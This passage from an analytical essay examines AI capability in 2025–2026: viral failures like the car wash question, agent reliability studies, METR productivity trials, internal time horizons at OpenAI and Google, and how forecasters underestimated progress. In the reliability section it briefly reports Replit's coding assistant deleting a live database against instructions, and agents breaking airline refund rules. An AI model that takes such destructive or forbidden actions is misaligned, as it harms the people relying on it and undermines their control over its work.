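| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 39% |

People needlessly took the laborious option about 10% of the time. Even Opus 4.6, which never missed a hidden requirement in the 100 questions, sometimes acted on one that wasn't there. Someone who tested the models with only the car wash question would have slightly overrated Opus 4.6 and badly underrated Opus 4.5. The middle column is based on only 16 questions, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

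### Knowing that the car must be there

Models that fail the question usually have the relevant knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times and got "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself 95% of the time, although that follow-up is a strong hint.

Jo then tried to fix the first answer. Telling the model that the user's car was parked in the driveway raised its score only to 30%. Instructing it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised it to 85%. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in 100 trials, but only between 0% and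 30% when they were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products.

Li and colleagues' paired questions give a reason to doubt such fixes. A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will also make it say "drive" more often. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked for the steps and resources the goal requires, which is close to Jo's method. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two versions of a question apart, and the gain was about four percentage points. Jo tested a single question with no counterpart, so the 85% could reflect better reasoning, more caution or both.

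*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for the same weakness, using 1,145 impossible requests full of distracting numbers, such as how to use a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model fell for them. They still suggest that this kind of mistake is not limited to old models.

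Wu and colleagues also found that models could often state the relevant fact once the distracting task was removed. This isn't surprising, because the test used cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and complied with the request anyway. The more useful finding is that Zhipu's GLM-5.1 noticed the trap and still complied on 44% of the requests.

The trend is easier to see when models of different ages answer the same questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that are easy for people, including whether to walk or sail a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. GPT-4o, from May 2024, got 39.7% right and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, got 70.7%, so the error rate halved in under two years. Tang chose questions that models tend to fail, and there are only five of each type, but they test the kind of silly mistake that people share publicly.

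### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described what Willison (2026) calls a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". One group had tried a free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and still judged AI by it. They shared videos of its voice mode getting the car wash question wrong. The other group paid for the strongest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *llms crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* names GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples of the models this second group used. Karpathy argued that both groups were describing something real. The voice mode did get simple questions wrong, and OpenAI's paid coding agent could spend an hour restructuring a large program without help.

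Willison added that many people don't realise how old the model behind the voice mode was, perhaps because they assume the AI you can talk to is the smartest one. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and Willison identified it as a model from the GPT-4o era. Models can be wrong about their own training, so this answer isn't proof, but it fits Karpathy's description of the feature as "slightly orphaned".

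GPT-4o came out 23 months before Karpathy's post. If time horizons double every seven months, they grew about tenfold in that time, and if they double every four months, more than fiftyfold. Someone who always used a two-year-old model would see progress at the normal pace, two years late, but someone who tried a free chatbot once, or who uses a feature that the company has stopped updating, sees none. That person could easily conclude, without any error of logic, that AI has stalled.

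Tests of the car wash question only partly support Karpathy. GPT-4o failed, and turning on reasoning fixed the failure in most of OpenAI's newer models. But GPT-5.4, one of The Decoder's two examples of a strong model, failed in Horrocks's test even with reasoning on. The same model could have restructured a programmer's codebase and then recommended walking to the car wash. Access to the best models would have removed some of the disagreement between the two groups, and the rest comes from the different tasks they gave the models.

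### How many people use the strongest models

Karpathy gave no figures for the size of the two groups, and there is little public data. Benedict Evans, an outside analyst whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, estimated that 90% or more of ChatGPT users don't pay.

Paying is also a rough measure of what people have seen, because free users get some access to strong models and subscribers often don't use them. Sam Altman posted better figures in August 2025, a few days after GPT-5 launched. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20 plan from 7% to 24%. If nine in ten users were on the free plan, about 9% of all users were using a reasoning model on a given day. Before the launch, nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, that figure would have been under 2%.

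So Karpathy was very probably right that most people had little experience of the best models. But the figures are more than a year old and cover only one company. Evans also thought OpenAI wanted advertising revenue partly to give free users its most powerful models, which would narrow the gap. None of this shows that free users are the ones who underestimate AI. To find out, researchers would have to survey people about both which models they use and what they expect from AI in the next few years.

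The second group can go wrong too, if programmers assume that AI is as good at everything else as it is at code.

### Where the jaggedness comes from

The phrase "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

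On 18 tasks related to launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Another task asked which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with only 60–70% of those with GPT-4. The researchers had designed that task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment shows that experienced professionals could fail to notice when they had reached such a task, but not how common such tasks are. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the phrase "jagged frontier" is still used.

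Karpathy gave two reasons why models improve faster at some things than at others. The first is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in five out of 100 attempts. A program can run the tests and pick out those five, and training then makes the model more likely to work the way it did in them. There is no equally easy and reliable way to pick out the five best of 100 wedding speeches. The second reason is that businesses pay a lot for good code, so AI companies put most of their effort into coding.

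The car wash question is a useful test of these reasons because its answer is as easy to check as a sum. A company could generate thousands of similar questions and grade the answers automatically. The failure therefore can't be due to difficulty of checking, though it might be due to lack of commercial interest.

A third reason is that models learn from different material than people do. Tang argues that a model has seen millions of examples in which walking is the sensible way to get somewhere nearby. People have seen cars being washed, but they rarely write down that the car has to be there, because everyone knows it. Li and colleagues' distance curves are consistent with this explanation, but a proper test would require training two models on different text and comparing them.

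How long a weakness is likely to last depends on which of these reasons explains it. One that persists only because nobody has trained against it, like the car wash question, could disappear within a single release. Weaknesses at tasks that are hard to check will probably last longer, even though companies have strong reasons to fix them. An example is research judgement, on which models did poorly in METR's November tests.

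## Where failures were informative: reliability and real work

Failures are much better evidence about progress when researchers collect them from a fixed set of tasks and compare models released at different times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on their own, in this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon take over much human work can make a serious case from results like these.

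### The same task five times

The researchers, all at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. Twenty-four of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26.

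Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers scored how consistent the results were:

consistency on a task = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The average over all tasks was low for every model, including the newest, so agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their attempts vary more.

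Other parts of reliability improved. Recent models were better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, and most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

An agent that fails five times out of five gets a consistency score of 1, the same as an agent that succeeds every time. The table compares two invented agents on ten tasks.

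| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy tasks | Always succeeds | Always succeeds |
| Seven hard tasks | Always fails | Succeeds 80% of the time |
| Accuracy | 30% | 86% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.55 |
| Tasks it would be expected to solve five times in a row | 3 | 5.3 |

The new agent is at least as good at every task, and better even for someone who needs five successes in a row, yet its consistency score is much lower. Part of the flat trend may therefore come from agents starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. This effect can't last if accuracy keeps rising, because an agent that is right 95% of the time must have a consistency score of at least 0.81. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

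### How much reliability a job needs

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds at the job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and it needs about 99.5% per step to succeed 90% of the time.

Checking an agent's work can help as much as using a better model. If a reviewer catches and corrects four out of five mistakes, an agent that gets 95% of steps right does as well as an unchecked agent that gets 99% right.

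Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who co-wrote the paper, are prominent proponents of the view that reliability limits deployment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more independently it works. Programmers review a coding assistant's output before using it, which the researchers think is why such assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. But nobody checks a refund before an AI customer-service agent issues it. An agent that handles 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

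Whether failures are predictable makes a large practical difference. An airline's agent might handle 900 of 1,000 daily requests correctly. If it fails only on bookings in two currencies, staff can take over those 100. If it fails at random and can't tell when it has failed, staff have to check all 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

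In a well-known incident, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The incident shows how much damage an agent can do, but not how often agents cause such damage. In the τ-bench tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A forecaster needs to know both that such errors were becoming rarer and that they still occurred.

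This argument concerns how soon companies can let agents work unsupervised. It gives no reason to think that capability has stopped growing.

### Developers who were slower with AI

METR ran the best-known test of AI in real work in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

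The developers took 19% longer with AI. They believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). The random assignment makes the measured slowdown good evidence about these developers and the tools of early 2025. Newcomers to a project might have gained more, since they have more to look up.

METR (2025) suggested that models could do well on benchmarks but help developers little partly because some of a developer's work, such as writing clear documentation, is hard to score automatically.

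The trial is out of date because its tools predate GPT-5. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February METR (2026) judged the results unreliable. Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. If AI saved half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half nothing, the average saving would be 20%, but an experiment without the first half would find no benefit.

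Some developers also ran several agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that this makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Bowley warns against posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

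### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure their agents' performance on real work without running an experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

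The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A low success rate matters less if a quick test can identify the good attempts. Four independent attempts with a 25% chance each would produce at least one success 68% of the time. Real attempts are less independent because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

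According to OpenAI's September report of the same name, the company measured success earlier in the year by having an AI classifier judge the outcome of each task, and it left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

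Staff also gave agents many more monitoring jobs, which agents do well, and this could raise the average even if the agents did not improve. At October's rates, the average would be 52% if half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, and 63% if 70% were monitoring. The change in tasks probably can't explain the whole rise, though, because the overall rate in March was below even October's rate for serving code.

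*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. A company can double its agents' success rate on some tasks without doubling its pace of research, because the slowest remaining steps still limit the whole process.

### Ten minutes or a working day

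Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what agents do in real research. The argument relies on the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared those horizons with the ones implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

| Estimate of the 80% time horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
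|---|---|---|
| From benchmarks, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| From benchmarks, for the frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the second row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If these are right, agents in late 2026 could reliably do only short jobs, although benchmarks suggested they could do a day's work or more.

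One of Naam's three objections is that the Epoch index may be a poor starting point, and METR's measurements support this. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at a little over an hour. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the frontier horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks. That is roughly twice as fast as METR's recent trend, which press coverage puts at one doubling every 3.6 months. At METR's pace, the horizon would have been between four and five hours, which is still more than 20 times OpenAI's internal figure but far less than 133 times.

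Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which comes from comparing OpenAI's data with the best models from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses matching models.

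The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix an experiment whose data no longer exist. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the success curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.6. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

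Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the difference in level. They do less to explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by the same factor each month and leave its growth rate unchanged.

Other differences make the two kinds of horizon hard to compare. METR bases task lengths on how long people new to a project take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same job counts as shorter in OpenAI's data, and the gap looks larger than it is. But alternative curves that METR (2026) considers reasonable would raise the benchmark horizons at 80% by up to a factor of two, which would widen the gap.

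The internal horizons are also imprecise. Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's suite were almost equally difficult for AI. If the same is true in real research, a change of a few percentage points in the success rate could move a horizon from ten minutes to five or 25.

The gap seems smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, 15 to 20 times as long. Naam is therefore very probably right that benchmark horizons are many times too long for real research, but the figures above 100 depend heavily on the conversion from the index.

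### Whether real work shows progress too

A large gap in level would not mean that real work had stopped improving. Several measures from outside benchmarks rose over the same period.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 | The mix of tasks changed |
| Survey estimates of how much AI multiplies the value of people's work | 1.3 times for March 2025 | 2 times for March 2026 | People judged their own work, partly from memory |
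| AI use by the median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day in mid-August 2026 | $2,400 a day in the November report | Measures use rather than results |

The survey figures come from METR (2026), which gives reasons to doubt their size. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the developers who had misjudged their own speed in 2025. The spending figures show that researchers wanted to use agents, though OpenAI was paying for its own product. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agent use was worth as much as $23,000 a day.

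Epoch AI instead studied finished work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates could be wrong, and more code is not always more useful, but the trend is in the same direction as OpenAI's success rates.

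None of these measures is as good as a repeated random trial would be, but each has a different weakness, so AI models probably improved at real work in 2026. How fast they improved is much less certain. Between March and October, the odds that an OpenAI agent would complete a task of two to four hours almost tripled. Under the success curve used earlier, this corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon in about seven months, which matches METR's original trend but is half as fast as its recent one. Real success curves are often flatter, in which case the same gain would represent more than one doubling.

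Forecasters can use these figures to correct their predictions, which they can't do with a viral failure. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to do a certain kind of research once their time horizon reaches a month, and uses METR's benchmark horizon to predict the date. If the horizon on real work is 20 times shorter, it is 4.3 doublings behind the benchmark horizon. The forecast is then about 16 months too early if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 30 months if it doubles every seven.

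OpenAI's agents failed at 77% of these two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October, but an embarrassing mistake by one of them would have looked the same in either month. If the odds of success keep growing at the same pace, agents should complete about 71% of these tasks by May 2027. A result near 50% on a similar mix of tasks would be evidence of a slowdown.

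## What forecasters and the public expected, and what happened

In forecasting tournaments, people make numerical predictions about what will happen by a set date, and the organisers later score them. These tournaments are the best record of how far people's expectations of AI differed from what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones. They made their final forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

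| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raise scores on all four tests at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated by a factor of at least 30 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

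On the 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Accuracy was not clearly related to how much danger people saw in AI or other threats, so the results don't show whose long-term fears are right.

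### A panel of experts, and Todd's review

In June 2025 the institute started asking a larger group new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who come from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes. FrontierMath here means the benchmark's three easier tiers.

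| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 40% |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
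| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Experts 10% | Solved in September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result is the weakest of these. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each. But those four had solved three different problems between them, so the advance over what AI could already do was smaller than a rise from one problem to five.

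The mathematics forecasts were much further off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd also reports having forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which would be off by more than 60 points. But the panel's published question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was for 2025, Todd missed by only about eight points. That would also fit Todd's claim to have been more bullish than most, since the median expert forecast for 2025 was 31%.

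The finding that nearly all the groups forecast too low is more secure than their ranking. Experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers to most of the panel's early questions. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on some measures.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that many had dismissed as extreme, did well as a forecast. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's own publishers that events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by September 2026.

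### Forecasters who followed AI closely

A different group predicted 2025 more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through X and an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
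|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

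The forecasters were right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue the companies earned, though its starting figure was several months old.

### How Cotra's forecast fell short

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among those 421 forecasters, predicted on 14 January 2026 how long METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks would be by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Growth seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

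METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them seemed to have happened already. In March, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

Cotra had relied on measurements and given a range, but the two measured trends available gave very different forecasts. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach about 18 hours after thirteen months if it doubled every seven months, and about 48 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra's median of 24 hours was close to the slower trend. Todd describes making the same mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two trends.

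But the correction may have gone too far. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to longer tasks by then. The 12-hour estimate that prompted the correction was very uncertain, and Cotra had warned against taking the number literally.

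Extending a trend worked better for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. Researchers measure this ability with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gives and what happens, so lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best language model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, with models improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 15 months, and the institute projected parity for late 2026.

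Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when each group expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning that its score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score. AI had not necessarily beaten them, so the forecasts could still turn out to be right.

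### What experts and the public believed in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent published views on timing, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists answered questions about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

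| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time between those dates | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 7.8 years |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the public's forecast for December had already come true.

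METR had never measured a long-run doubling time much above seven months, yet the median answers from all three groups imply that growth would soon become far slower, and the public's imply that it would nearly stop. The exact doubling times implied are only a guide, because medians from separate questions don't have to describe any one person's view.

People's expectations also depended on the survey question. In 2025, the public gave lower forecasts than experts in 71% of comparisons and higher ones in 21%. For example, the public expected AI to assist with 10% of US work hours in 2030, while experts expected 18%. But when the panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, the public predicted that 26% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, slightly more than the 23% experts predicted. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) discusses a correction clarifying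 that respondents were predicting this share, not the probability of rapid progress.

The public's views also changed less than those of experts and superforecasters. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panel members twice rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

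*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. The paper leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of predicting such AI in 15 to 25 years.

None of these comparisons separates people who use the strongest models from people who use free ones or no models at all. To check whether careless answers explained the low forecasts, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public with good and bad forecasting records and found no consistent difference. That doesn't show whether experience with current models matters, because a careful forecaster may have seen only an old chatbot.

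### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of AI arriving later than promised. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The panel estimated that driverless cars from all companies provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

People who doubted promises of driverless cars often pointed to rare failures, and they were right to. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. A 100-mile demonstration will go smoothly 99% of the time, and a driver who watches the road can correct the occasional mistake. But a driverless fleet that covers 300,000 miles a day would make 30 dangerous mistakes daily. Forecasters needed to know the rate of rare failures because there would be no driver to correct them.

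That history still divides forecasters. One panelist wrote, "At every point in the past this has seemed much closer than in actuality." Another noted that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had grown about 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025. For 2030, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. Even the superforecasters' figure requires the share to double about every 15 months, so forecasters can be cautious about when a technology will arrive without expecting it to stall.

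Other bold forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

- that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- that it would write 90% of code by 2025
- that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

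Of the five predictions, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right. Whether agents have "joined the workforce" also depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

These misses are compatible with Todd's results. Most of the failed forecasts were that AI would replace people or work without them, which takes reliability as well as capability. The forecasts that proved too low were mainly about test scores, mathematics and revenue.

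### Why most forecasts were too low

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth by intuition. In experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Todd admits to a related error, failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

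This can explain only part of the panel's error. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the little over eight months to the end of 2026. That is one doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. Experts seem to have understood that growth was exponential but used an outdated rate. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. For later years, the panel's answers imply a slowdown, and the experts' written reasons suggest that many expected one. Those who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath often thought the fastest progress was already over.

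Base rates probably mattered more for the Millennium Prize problems. Many of the experts who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of a new solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, close to the median expert's forecasts of 10% and 20%. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if forecasters assumed that AI would change little before 2030. A base rate from human mathematicians couldn't account for how quickly the models were improving at mathematics.

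Some panelists distrusted what companies said. One called a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive about AI-written code "a fantastic dud". This distrust was reasonable, because such predictions had often failed, but it also led people to discount a good one. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as the one on fluid flow, within "a year or year and a half". Experts who gave high forecasts often cited this prediction, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored or dismissed it. OpenAI solved the problem about two months after that window closed. Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18.

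Unfamiliarity with current models may explain why some groups forecast lower scores than others. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 27% among the public, 31% among the panel experts and 40% in the AI-focused group. The 40% forecast was almost exactly right. However, the groups started with different information. The panel was told that the best score so far was 19%, while many in the AI-focused group knew OpenAI had announced a score of about 24% for o3.

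The evidence that striking failures caused the underestimates is much weaker. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were already far too low before ChatGPT existed, so the viral failures of later years can't explain them, although critics had been publishing GPT-3's mistakes since 2020. In Murphy and colleagues' summary of the panelists' reasons, those who gave low forecasts rarely relied on particular mistakes. They wrote about scarce training data, unsuitable model designs and slow regulators. One wrote that AI "is a black box that hallucinates", but was arguing about how widely scientists would use it, which depends partly on its reliability.

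In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now considers them close, and the improvements he lists include counting the r's in "strawberry", which models famously used to get wrong. His main reason for the earlier doubt, though, was that models had not seemed good at producing new insights.

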